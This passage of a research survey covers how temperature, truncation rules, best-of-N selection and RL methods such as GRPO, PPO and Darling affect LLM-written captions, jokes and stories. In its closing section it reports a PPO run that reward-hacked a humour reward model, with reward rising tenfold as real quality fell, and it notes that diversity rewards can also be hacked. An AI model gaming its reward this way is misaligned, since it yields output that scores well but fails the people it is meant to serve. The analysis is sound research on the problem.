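This crossover depends on quality being graded rather than pass/fail. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026) points out that for a single task with a pass/fail result, the best temperature can't depend on the number of samples, because the chance of at least one success always rises with the chance of success on each attempt. The rule holds for the invented captions. If a pass means a quality of at least 5.5, the low temperature passes more often (16% against 13%) and is better at every N. If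 a pass means at least 6.0, the high temperature passes more often (4.8% against 2.3%) and is better even for a single attempt. With graded quality, a larger N makes higher thresholds matter more, and the high temperature is better at producing captions that meet them.

With pass/fail results, the best temperature can still rise with N when one setting has to serve many tasks. In an invented example with two prompts, a low temperature succeeds on 50% of attempts at the easy prompt and 0.1% at the hard one, while a high temperature succeeds on 30% and 1%. With one attempt per prompt, the average success rate is 25% at the low temperature and 15.5% at the high one. With 100 attempts per prompt, both temperatures are almost certain to succeed on the easy prompt, so the difference comes from the hard one. The average is then 55% at the low temperature and 82% at the high one.

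*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) found that, for Mistral-Instruct-7B, a small instruction-tuned model, problems that took more attempts to solve tended to have higher optimal temperatures. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) calculates the best possible mixture of temperatures across samples and finds that it usually gains only a little over one temperature chosen to suit the number of samples. Both results concern tasks with a definite success or failure. If they carry over to captions, someone who plans to draw 100 of them should tune the temperature for 100 draws, since the best setting for one draw may be too low.

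### Temperature and stories

Many people call temperature the "creativity parameter" of a language model. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this idea in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024), using Llama 2-Chat 70B, now an old model, and the prompt "Write a story." They used seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2. Their baseline was the story the model writes when it always picks the most probable token. Thirty-six people each read five of 31 other stories and rated how well each one held together, and how novel and how typical it was compared with the baseline.

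For each one-unit increase in temperature, novelty rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and the stories became about 0.24 points harder to follow. Temperature had no significant effect on typicality or on cohesion, which is how well the sentences connect. Peeperkorn and colleagues also generated 100 stories at each temperature and compared their embeddings. The high-temperature stories covered much the same range as the cooler ones, although a small sample covered more of that range at a high temperature.

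The experiment was small, with one prompt and only five stories at most temperatures. The model could also choose only among the 50 most probable tokens at each step, which kept the stories from becoming completely incoherent at the highest temperatures. More importantly for best-of-N, the analysis concerns how ratings change on average. Raising the temperature could have a weak average effect and still usefully increase the number of very good stories, but detecting that increase would take far more than five stories per temperature.

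Later work also found that the average effect is small. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found no visible relationship between temperature and its measure of convergent creativity, which means arriving at a fitting answer rather than producing many different ones. Readers' rankings are related to temperature in some way, though. In *Before and After Temperature*, Parupudi, Ponnada and Kaushal (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B respond to 500 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. On a subset of 150, a measure of how much temperature had changed the token probabilities correlated at 0.87 with how people ranked the responses for creativity. The measure could be a useful automatic score, but the result doesn't establish that the best of many samples at a high temperature would beat the best of many at a low one.

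After preference training, temperature may have little effect on how much a model's stories vary. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 and the top-p threshold from 0.85 to 1.0 for several versions of OLMo, an open model. The top-p threshold had no consistent effect. Temperature made a noticeable difference only for the version with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the similarity score among the model's own stories fell from 99.2 to 76.9.

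The ratio formula suggests why. If training has given one token a probability of 99.9% and its only alternative 0.1%, a temperature of 1.5 raises the alternative to just 1%. A temperature high enough to make such a model's output varied also produces nonsense wherever the model is less certain.

### Min-p sampling

Min-p sampling, introduced by Nguyen and colleagues, is meant to keep text coherent at high temperatures. It discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable token's. With a fraction of 0.1 and a temperature of 3, "light" has a probability of 34.4% in the rainbow sentence, so the cut-off is 3.44%. Only "light" and "sunlight" exceed it, and rescaling raises "light" to 81%. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 would have raised it only to 38%. In the fantasy sentence, no word dominates, so the cut-off is about 1.2% and many words survive. Min-p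 therefore allows more variety when the probability is spread across many words.

Nguyen and colleagues reported that, in creative writing judged by GPT-4 Turbo, min-p sampling at a temperature of 1.5 beat ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 in 56.5% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. But some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. At a temperature of 1.5, top-p sampling with thresholds from 0.9 to 0.98 won between 0% and 2% of comparisons, while sampling with no truncation reportedly won 53%. Top-p only removes improbable tokens, so it should not make the text that much worse.

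They also had 54 people rate stories by Llama 3 70B for quality and diversity, and concluded that min-p did better on both. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed the data in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and disagreed. The min-p paper had originally left out the scores for ordinary sampling, a third of the total. With these included, min-p was significantly better in only one of 12 comparisons after correcting for multiple comparisons, and more participants had named ordinary sampling as their favourite than min-p. In the contests judged by a language model, min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as ordinary sampling. On school-level mathematics problems, the methods performed about equally when Schaeffer and colleagues tuned each the same amount.

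Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second human study. They had discovered that their software applied the temperature after truncation, which weakens the effect of truncation, and they switched to software that applies it before. They also replaced short paragraphs with complete stories and told readers to penalise incoherence. In the first study, readers had given 7 or 8 out of 10 to a passage in which "water cascader down massive cavern". One set of quality ratings from the second study, on a scale of 1 to 10, looks like this:

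| Temperature | No truncation | Top-p, 0.9 | Min-p, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.43 | 6.67 | 7.57 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 7.37 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.23 | 5.80 |

Min-p prevents collapse at a temperature of 3, but stories at that temperature were still worse than those from either min-p or ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1. Schaeffer and colleagues' main objection is that min-p has its largest advantage at settings that are a poor choice for anyone who wants good stories.

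For best-of-N, a lower average would be acceptable if the stories became more varied, but min-p's stories may have become less varied when the temperature rose from 1 to 2 with a looser cut-off of 0.05. Their quality fell from 7.33 to 6.03. Their reported diversity rose from 6.63 to 7.80, but Schaeffer and colleagues checked the public data and concluded that the 7.80 should have been 5.80.

Other comparisons also cast doubt on whether the choice of truncation rule matters much. *Control the Temperature* (2025) found that min-p, top-p and several similar rules usually trade quality for diversity at about the same rate. Its method improved on min-p at high temperatures by choosing the most probable token at some positions and sampling at the others, so raising the temperature for only part of a text may work better than raising it throughout.

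*Top-H Decoding* (2025) is more relevant to vivid prose because its judge scored imagery separately. With Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1, imagery scored 6.60 out of 10 under top-p and 7.65 under min-p on one prompt, and 7.05 and 7.55 on another. The paper's own method, which limits the randomness of each token choice, scored slightly higher, at 8.05 and 7.90. But min-p's overall average was higher than top-p's on the first prompt and lower on the second, so the ranking of the two seems to depend on the prompt.

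### Temperature and jokes

The evidence on jokes is thinner. Evstafev (2025), in *Optimizing Humor Generation in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models for jokes for software developers, using five prompts and 11 temperatures from 0 to 1. A language model scored each joke on a mixture of humour, originality, relevance, tone and brevity. Most models scored highest at temperatures of 0.5 or below, but DeepSeek's reasoning model scored highest at 1.0 and Mistral Large at 0.9.

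The result is plausible for a single attempt, but the experiment is too weak to establish it. No people rated the jokes, and the judge, DeepSeek's reasoning model, was also one of the models tested. Each model wrote one joke per prompt at each temperature, so its score at each temperature is based on only five jokes, and chance could easily decide which of the 11 temperatures scored highest. Evstafev says in some places that 73% of models peaked at 0.5 or below and in another that 64% did, but neither percentage matches a whole number of models out of 13.

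Scoring jokes one at a time also favours low temperatures, because it doesn't penalise a model for telling the same competent joke at every request. With best-of-N, choosing from 100 copies of that joke is no better than generating it once. To choose a temperature for best-of-N, an experimenter would have to draw a large batch at each setting and have people rate the funniest joke from each batch, rather than average the ratings of all the jokes.

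## Can reinforcement learning reach writing that the starting model almost never samples?

Best-of-N has to search again for every text, because selection leaves the model unchanged. If good captions turn up once in 10,000 samples, finding each one takes about 10,000 draws. Reinforcement learning searches during training, and afterwards the model may write such captions on the first attempt. How rare they can be at the start depends on how heavily training penalises changes to the model and whether it samples enough good captions to reward.

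### Where training would end with unlimited samples

Training usually aims for a high average reward with little change to the model. For one prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting model's probability for the text $y$, $\pi(y)$ the trained model's probability and $r(y)$ the reward. The quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence, and $\beta$ sets its price. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution in a few lines. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so we add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that condition, differentiate with respect to $\pi(y)$ and set the result to zero:

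$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$, and collecting everything that is the same for all texts into a constant $Z$, gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that no other solution does as well. The objective equals $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The formula for $\pi^*$ resembles the softmax, with $\beta$ in place of the temperature. Physicists call it the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered it independently.

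Suppose that a hit earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. A starting hit rate of $p$ then becomes

$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.2, $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 148, so the odds of a hit rise 148-fold. This raises the hit rate to 60% if it starts at 1%, but to only 148 in a million, or about 0.015%, if it starts at one in a million.

| Starting hit rate | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
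|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| One in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

The improvement stops at 60% because going further would increase the penalty more than the reward. Reaching 60% takes about 2.1 nats of divergence, while producing only hits would take 4.6. The extra 2.5 nats would add 0.5 to the penalty but only 0.4 to the reward.

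With a weaker penalty, even the one-in-a-million text becomes almost certain. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues mention 0.04 as a common value of $\beta$ for checkable tasks, and most of their own runs had no penalty at all. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so these values mean little without the scale of the reward. Developers can choose to loosen the penalty, but this is riskier for humour than for mathematics, because a dull caption that the judge rewards by mistake gets the same 148-fold boost as a good one.

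The formula also keeps equally rewarded texts in the same proportions. If one old joke makes up 90% of a model's successful outputs before training, it still makes up 90% of them afterwards, however high the success rate becomes.

### What the model learns from a group of samples

The formula describes the best solution given the reward of every possible text. Real training only finds out the rewards of the texts it samples. GRPO draws a group of samples for each prompt and works out an advantage for each one, which measures how much better it did than the rest. The standard version, as set out by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, is

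$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

The update raises the probability of the tokens in a text with a positive advantage and lowers it for a text with a negative advantage, in proportion to the size of the advantage. As in PPO, clipping limits how far one batch of samples can change any token's probability.

In a group of eight captions with a single hit, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The hit gets an advantage of 2.65 and each miss gets −0.38. If all eight captions miss, or all eight hit, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

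This makes rare hits very expensive to find. The table assumes a run of 10,000 groups of eight captions.

| Starting hit rate | Chance that a group has both hits and misses | Useful groups in the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 773 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 8 |
| One in a million | 0.0008% | 0.08 |

If the starting model produced such writing once in a million samples, the run would most likely finish without a single useful group and leave the model unchanged, even with a value of $\beta$ for which the formula gives 99.8%.

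A reward model gives decimal scores, so captions rarely tie and nearly every group provides a training signal, but the differences in score may be meaningless. Suppose seven captions score 5.0 and the eighth scores 5.1 because of noise in the judge. Dividing by the standard deviation gives them the same advantages, −0.38 and 2.65, as the group with one real hit. Li and colleagues leave out the division for this reason. Without it, the 5.1 caption has an advantage of about 0.09, compared with 0.88 for the real hit.

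### A puzzle world with a rare right move

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues show most clearly how many useful groups a run needs. They built a text game in which a player has to overcome an obstacle, such as a locked chest, with one of two tools, such as a key and a hammer. The key normally opens the chest but fails by chance one time in five. In 5% of cases the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. The player can't tell the two kinds of failure apart. After one failure with the key, the chance that the lock has changed is 21%. After two, it is 57%, and the hammer is the better choice.

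They trained models of 10.7 million parameters, tiny by current standards, from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player. They varied how often that player switched to the hammer in time, which made the right move either fairly common in the training games (1 in 23 decisions after two failures) or extremely rare (1 in 23,000). They then used GRPO to reward the models for leaving the room within a few moves. A normal run had 102,400 attempts.

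When the original games had regularly shown the switch, training made the models more decisive. They chose the hammer more often after two failures, up from 56% to 77% of the time, and less often after only one, when it is too early to switch, down from 22% to 10%.

When the switch was rare, a run usually learned it for all nine test obstacles or for none. Of 210 runs at various levels of rarity, 138 learned it for none, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some. At the rarest levels, every run failed, and training cut the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half, because the key still worked most of the time and kept earning rewards. A humour run could fail in the same way if safe, competent jokes keep earning fair scores while the better kind of joke is never sampled.

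In the successful runs, the model learned more than the particular moves it had tried. In one run, it never used the hammer on a certain obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching to the hammer there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit of trying the other tool from its successes on other obstacles. If captions work like this, a good comic habit only has to succeed often enough on some cartoons, and training doesn't need to find a good caption for every one.

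Whether a run succeeded depended mainly on one number, which Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could calculate from the starting model before training began. It is the expected number of groups with at least one attempt that switches to the hammer and wins:

$$D = \sum_i \left(1-(1-q_i)^N\right)$$

Here $q_i$ is the chance that a single attempt in group $i$ does so, and $N$ is the size of the group. A run had about a one in ten chance of learning the switch with 10 such groups, an even chance with about 35, and about a nine in ten chance with 80.

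The number of groups containing a success matters more than the total number of successes, because a second success in the same group adds little. When 102,400 attempts were divided into groups of 4 or 16, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch, compared with 1 of 10 when they were divided into 400 groups of 256. Showing the same 400 problems eight times each, which also meant eight times as many attempts, raised this to 10 of 10.

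The count also explains why four to eight times the normal budget was enough for most runs to learn the 1-in-232 switch, and it had predicted the number of successes almost exactly. For a switch ten times rarer, it predicts that a run would need about 40 times the normal budget for a 50% chance of success. Splitting a budget across several fresh starts works badly. One long run succeeded from 9 of 10 starting models, while eight short runs with the same total budget produced at least one success from only 3 of 10.

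Applying the figure of 35 successful groups to prose would be a mistake. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that it varied even within their own game. A run needed two or three times as many successful groups with a lower learning rate, and about one and a half times as many with a strong KL penalty. All of their puzzles also depend on one trick, so every success strengthens the same skill, whereas a good pun and a good piece of absurdity may have much less in common. If 35 held for captions, a hit rate of 0.01% would require sampling about 350,000 captions in groups of eight, and the real requirement could be far higher.

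The game also has a perfect judge. If a humour judge instead wrongly rewarded one dull caption in 100 (an invented error rate), and only 0.01% of the model's captions were funny, about 99% of the rewarded captions would be dull. The model would then mostly learn to write more dull captions.

### Rewarding the parts of a joke

Training can reach a much rarer joke if the reward gives credit for parts of it. Suppose that a joke needs a surprising turn and a connection that makes sense of the surprise, and that each appears independently in 1% of samples (invented numbers). Both appear together in 0.01%. With $\beta$ at 0.2 and a reward of 1 for the complete joke only, the best possible solution raises the complete joke's frequency to 1.5%. With a reward of 1 for each part, each part rises from 1% to 60%, and the complete joke to 60% of 60%, or 36%.

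That comparison makes partial credit look better than it is, because a complete joke now earns 2 instead of 1. The next table separates the effect of partial credit from the effect of the larger reward. A group of eight samples is useful if their rewards are not all the same.

| Reward | Complete jokes at the optimum | Useful groups in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the complete joke | 1.5% | 8 |
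| 2 for the complete joke | 69% | 8 |
| 1/2 for each part | 1.2% | about 1,500 |
| 1 for each part | 36% | about 1,500 |

For the same maximum reward, partial credit lowers the optimum from 1.5% to 1.2% when a complete joke earns 1, and from 69% to 36% when it earns 2. It helps because the model can learn from roughly 1,500 groups instead of 8. Giving a reward of 2 only for the complete joke has the best optimum in the table, but a run with eight useful groups might never get near it.

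Partial credit leaves many half-finished jokes. When each part appears in 60% of texts, 48% of texts have only one part. Such a text might look like GPT-4.1's coupon reply in the oogiri study, which was unexpected but unconnected to anything. The remedy is to switch to rewarding only complete jokes once they are common enough, similar to what Sun and colleagues did with their programming puzzles. A second round of training that starts from the model with a 36% rate, with a reward of 1 for complete jokes and the same $\beta$, could raise the rate to almost 99%.

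Real jokes may not divide so neatly. A surprising turn is easy to write if it needn't connect with anything, so each part probably makes the other harder, and the complete joke would then be rarer than the calculation assumes. Mastering the parts may also not be enough for reinforcement learning to work, but Qu found that a modest amount of supervised training on combinations can get a model to the point where it does.

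### Evidence from tasks with checkable answers

Yue and colleagues found that starting models overtook their trained versions when both had enough attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain the result. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level mathematics problems each model could solve, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the starting model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. During training, accuracy on a single attempt rose while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

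Factual questions show a similar pattern. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train three models to answer such questions without reasoning first. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on one set of questions rose from 21% to 34%. A trained model often did as well in one or two attempts as its starting model did in 16 or 32, but the gap was considerably narrower when both had 256 attempts. Yang and colleagues conclude that training mostly raised the probability of correct answers that the model could already produce but rarely did.

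The researchers also trained on only the questions that the starting model had answered wrongly in all 128 test samples. These questions made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full improvement. Training on questions that the model usually got right produced 31%. The starting model could produce some of the missing answers, but only rarely, so they turned up during training and earned a reward. The trained models also correctly answered between 6% and 13% of new questions that their starting models had missed in all 128 samples. They had never received a reward for those facts, so the improvement must have carried over from other questions, as it did between obstacles in the puzzle game.

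Training failed when rewards were too scarce. The models did not improve meaningfully on SimpleQA, a set of difficult questions that they answered correctly about 4% to 5% of the time before training. A stricter judge had almost the same effect on easier questions. When Yang and colleagues rewarded only exact matches to the reference wording, Qwen reached 25% instead of 34%.

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can reach outputs the starting model almost never samples comes from tasks in which a model acts over many turns and sees the result of each action. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested four such tasks, including writing code and querying databases. The trained models stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts grew, if each attempt allowed enough turns.

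The trained models weren't better at individual moves. On FrozenLake, a simple grid game, the trained model chose the better move in only 43% of matched situations. But after Zhu and colleagues planted a mistake, it went on to succeed 51% of the time, compared with 39% for the starting model. In a computer-terminal task, the trained model's individual actions were nearly as probable under the starting model as that model's own. But over a whole successful attempt, including the reasoning, the differences in log probability added up to about 228 nats, so the starting model would in practice never have produced the same sequence.

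A caption is more like a factual answer, because it is short and the model writes it in one go. A long story is more like the multi-turn tasks, because it is a series of choices that can each be unremarkable even when the whole is extremely improbable. This gives some reason to think reinforcement learning could extend a model's range further in stories than in captions. But a model writing a story gets no error message when a scene goes wrong, so it has fewer chances to recover from mistakes unless it drafts and revises.

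Comparing models over hundreds of attempts also works less well for humour than for mathematics. The method relies on recognising a success, and more attempts give a humour judge more chances to mistake a bad joke for a good one. Variety matters more for humour too, because a model that always tells the same good joke soon stops being funny, while users of a mathematics model lose nothing they care about if it always solves a problem by the same correct method.

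### Getting rarer texts into the training samples

A text can earn a reward only if the model samples it, so developers can try to make the training samples more varied. The obvious way is to raise the temperature while collecting them. A temperature of 1.5 can raise a word's probability from 0.1% to about 1%, as in the earlier example. If a joke depends on that word, the chance that a group of eight samples includes it rises from 0.8% to about 8%. As in best-of-N, a higher temperature also causes more mistakes elsewhere in the text, and these can easily ruin the only sample that contains the good line.

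Other methods change where the samples come from. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) proposes also sampling from a smaller model in the same family, then gradually shifting towards samples from the model in training. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) instead fine-tuned the starting model, Qwen3 8B, to produce more varied output, then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps on mathematics. It ended up better at mathematics than the ordinary Qwen3 8B given the same GRPO training, although the fine-tuning alone hadn't consistently improved its mathematics. This gives some support to the idea that variety helps learning, but the test didn't include any jokes or stories.

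### Rewarding the best of several samples

Ordinary training rewards each sample for its own quality, which favours reliable, unadventurous writing. Training can instead reward a set of samples for the quality of its best member. In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) show how to do this by adjusting the rewards before the update. The version in their experiments rewards a sample only for how far it raises the best score in a set of $k$ samples.

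In an invented example, four captions score 4, 6, 6 and 9. If the reward is the highest score among the four, the 9 gets a credit of 3, its lead over the next best, and the others get 0. Subtracting the mean, as GRPO does, would give +2.75 to the 9, −0.25 to each 6 and −2.25 to the 4. Mean subtraction therefore strongly discourages captions like the one that scored 4. The best-of-four method treats that caption the same as the 6s, so it doesn't penalise a failed daring caption more than a safe one.

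Walder and Karkhanis illustrate this with a toy problem in which the reward rises up to an edge and then drops to zero. As $k$ grows, the best strategy is to aim closer to the edge, because only one of the $k$ samples needs to land just short of it. Some humour may be similar, in that a line gets funnier as it gets bolder until it stops working.

The clearest benefit came on the easier puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a test of finding patterns in coloured grids. Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 9B with 16 samples per puzzle until it stopped finding new solutions.

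| Training rewards | Training puzzles solved at least once | New puzzles, one attempt | New puzzles, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sample separately | 12.0% | 2.0% | 8.2% |
| Best of 4 | 82.3% | 22.0% | 38.2% |
| Best of 8 | 84.1% | 26.7% | 44.5% |

If all 16 attempts in a group fail, this method still produces no training signal. It seems to help by keeping the samples varied for longer, so that fewer groups fail completely. On easier tasks there was a trade-off. After training on mathematics problems with a reward for the best of eight attempts, Gemma did better with 16 attempts (48.4% against 42.6%) but slightly worse with one (20.7% against 22.2%). Starting with this reward and later switching to ordinary rewards avoided the loss on single attempts.

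In this version of the method no sample gets a negative score, so the scores in a group don't average to zero and the updates are noisier than necessary. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues correct this by subtracting a baseline (*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, 2026). Across five mathematics tests, their method raised the success rate within 256 attempts by 5.2% on one model and 2.4% on another.

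All of these results come from tasks with reliable checks. The method also works with graded scores, so it would be easy to try on captions. However, a reward for the best of several samples depends heavily on the highest scores, which are the ones a weak judge is most likely to get wrong.

### Rewarding variety

The results on creative writing come from Darling, a method by Li and colleagues that rewards variety as well as quality. It uses a classifier, trained on human labels, to detect whether two answers to the same prompt mean essentially the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it in meaning, and its reward is its quality score multiplied by that diversity.

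The paper illustrates the calculation with four short jokes about programming. Two of them use the same pun on "bug", so each differs from only two of the other three and has a diversity of 2/3. The remaining two jokes have a diversity of 1. The method multiplies diversity by quality. If the bug jokes had a quality score of 9 and another joke had 7 (invented scores), the bug jokes would each get a reward of 6 and the other joke would get 7, despite its lower quality score. A strange answer with a quality score of 0 would still get no reward.

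Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, sampling eight responses per prompt and scoring their quality with a reward model. They then tested the models on EQ-Bench, a creative-writing test, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. In a separate test, they counted how many different answers each model gave to the same question.

| Model | EQ-Bench rating | Different answers |
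|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 636 | 5.28 |
| with GRPO | 659 | 2.08 |
| with Darling | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B before training | 737 | 2.95 |
| with GRPO | 1261 | 2.31 |
| with Darling | 1531 | 4.26 |

Ordinary GRPO reduced the variety of both models' outputs, severely for the smaller one. Darling preserved the smaller model's variety, increased the larger model's, and produced the best writing scores. Compared with models of similar overall rating, the smaller Darling model did best on the criteria for originality and avoiding clichés. Li and colleagues also tested a method that gives extra reward to improbable texts. It scored 724 on the smaller model and 1346 on the larger, better than ordinary GRPO but well below Darling. Improbable wording can express a familiar idea, so rewarding different meanings is probably the better approach.

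More varied outputs aren't always better. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) added a diversity reward to the training of a model that proposes research ideas. The ideas did not become more alike during training, but they weren't markedly more effective than those from training without the added reward.

A model can also hack a diversity reward. For that reason, *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) doesn't directly measure differences in wording or meaning in its reward, and instead compares stories by genre, style, tone and the names in them. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes a variant of GRPO that can also multiply the reward by how far an answer departs from a fixed set of reference answers. This would discourage a model from repeating the same few jokes across groups of answers, a repetition that comparing answers within one group can't detect.

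The Darling scores for creative writing are the most promising evidence in this area, but they all came from language models, and nobody asked human readers whether the texts were better. The scores also don't show that training reached writing that the starting model almost never produced. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B recommended Amazon all four times it was asked where to buy a leather wallet. After Darling training, it recommended Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice. Four samples are too few to tell whether the starting model would have given one of those answers once in 20 attempts or once in a million. Li and colleagues didn't compare the trained models' writing with the best of many samples from the starting models, so the higher ratings could reflect stories that the starting models already wrote occasionally.

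## What happened when models were trained or filtered to write funnier captions?

Two direct tests of selection and reinforcement learning on humour used data from the *New Yorker* caption contest. In *Humor in AI*, Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind verbalized sampling, tried best-of-N, SFT, PPO and DPO on a small model from 2023. In *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Lange (2026) tried GRPO on a newer small model. GRPO didn't help, and Lange spends most of the thesis investigating why.

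### Ten captions against ten captions

Zhang and colleagues collected 2.2 million captions from 365 contests, along with 284 million reader ratings on a scale of 1 (unfunny), 2 (somewhat funny) and 3 (funny). The average caption scored 1.21, and the ten best in each contest averaged only 1.82.

The main model was Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It couldn't see the cartoons, so it worked from written descriptions. It wrote ten captions for each of 91 cartoons kept out of training. A GPT-4 model then compared these with ten human captions from one of four tiers: ranks 1 to 10, 200 to 209, 1,000 to 1,009, and the middle of the ranking.

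In the overall comparison, GPT-4 Turbo received a description of the cartoon and chose the funnier of two groups of ten captions. In the best-pick comparison, GPT-4o received the cartoon itself, picked the funniest caption from each group and chose between those two. When people had written both groups, GPT-4 Turbo identified the higher-ranked group 77.5% of the time and GPT-4o did so 70.5% of the time.

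The five versions of Mistral differed as follows:

- The zero-shot version was the starting model with a detailed prompt.
- Best-of-N drew 50 captions and kept the ten with the highest scores from a reward model, so it selected ten from 50 rather than one.
- SFT imitated human captions, mostly from the top 1,000 of each contest.
- PPO trained the model to score well with the same reward model, which had learned from pairs of human captions with clearly different ratings.
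- DPO trained directly on pairs of that kind, beginning from a model that had already had some SFT.

These are the shares of overall comparisons that each version won, in percent:

| Version | Top 10 | 200–209 | 1,000–1,009 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 4.95 | 8.79 | 11.54 | 25.82 |
| Best-of-N | 6.59 | 16.48 | 21.43 | 35.71 |
| SFT | 3.85 | 4.40 | 7.14 | 14.29 |
| PPO | 8.79 | 9.34 | 11.54 | 24.73 |
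| DPO | 9.34 | 13.74 | 17.58 | 31.32 |

And these are the shares of best-pick comparisons:

| Version | Top 10 | 200–209 | 1,000–1,009 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1.65 | 1.65 | 3.85 | 12.64 |
| Best-of-N | 1.65 | 2.20 | 3.30 | 10.44 |
| SFT | 0.55 | 2.20 | 1.65 | 8.24 |
| PPO | 2.20 | 3.30 | 8.24 | 13.19 |
| DPO | 10.44 | 15.93 | 14.29 | 30.22 |

All the percentages are multiples of 1/182, which suggests two comparisons per cartoon. A gap of one percentage point is therefore about two comparisons, and many of the gaps in these tables are too small to be meaningful.

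### Better groups without a better best caption

Best-of-N won more overall comparisons than the zero-shot version in every tier. Against median captions, the win rate rose from 25.8% (47 wins) to 35.7% (65 wins). But best-of-N did no better in the best-pick comparisons. It won four fewer of those against median captions, which could easily be chance.

A perfect judge would have improved both the average caption and the best one. If quality follows a bell curve, keeping the best ten of 50 captions raises the group's average by about 1.4 standard deviations. It also raises the quality of the group's best caption by about 0.7 standard deviations, because that caption is now the best of 50 instead of the best of ten.

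Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward model favoured a small set of decent captions, none of them outstanding. Diversity scores based on embeddings support this. Groups of human captions scored about 0.75, zero-shot captions 0.53 and best-of-N captions 0.49. When ten captions are similar, a judge picking the best one has little to choose from.

There are at least two other possibilities. The 50 samples may not have included an outstanding caption, which would be a limit set by the starting model. Or the gain in the overall comparison may partly come from its judge, which read a description of the cartoon but never saw it. To separate these possibilities, people would have to read all 50 captions for each cartoon and mark the good ones, which nobody did.

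For a cartoon of aliens lost in a shopping mall, the best-of-N caption was a riddle, complete with answer, about what to call it when aliens invade your favourite mall. A winning human caption was "Do you think death rays would be considered electronics or sporting goods?" A reward model might score the riddle well because it is recognisably a joke and relates to the picture.

### Did PPO do worse than best-of-N?

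Zhang and colleagues' results are more mixed than their claim that PPO could not match best-of-N with the same reward model. Best-of-N was clearly ahead in three of the four overall comparisons, but PPO won more often against the top ten (8.8% versus 6.6%) and in all four best-pick comparisons. Most of PPO's leads are tiny, with margins of one, two, nine and five wins out of 182 in the best-pick comparisons.

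The comparison was also unfair to PPO. It needed a simpler prompt than the zero-shot version to produce sensible text, and with that prompt the untrained model won only 17.0% of overall comparisons with median captions, instead of 25.8%. PPO first improved on this and then got much worse:

| Iteration | Wins against median captions | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.03% | 0.006 |
| 10 | 24.73% | 0.026 |
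| 20 | 16.48% | 0.019 |
| 30 | 9.89% | 0.131 |
| 40 | 6.04% | 0.136 |
| 50 | 4.95% | 0.259 |

Between iterations 10 and 50 of PPO training, the reward rose tenfold while the win rate fell by four fifths, which is reward hacking. The reward model picked the better of two human captions about 74% of the time, but PPO soon produced captions unlike those the reward model had learned from. Zhang and colleagues add that humour may be unusually sensitive to this, since a small change of wording can ruin a joke.

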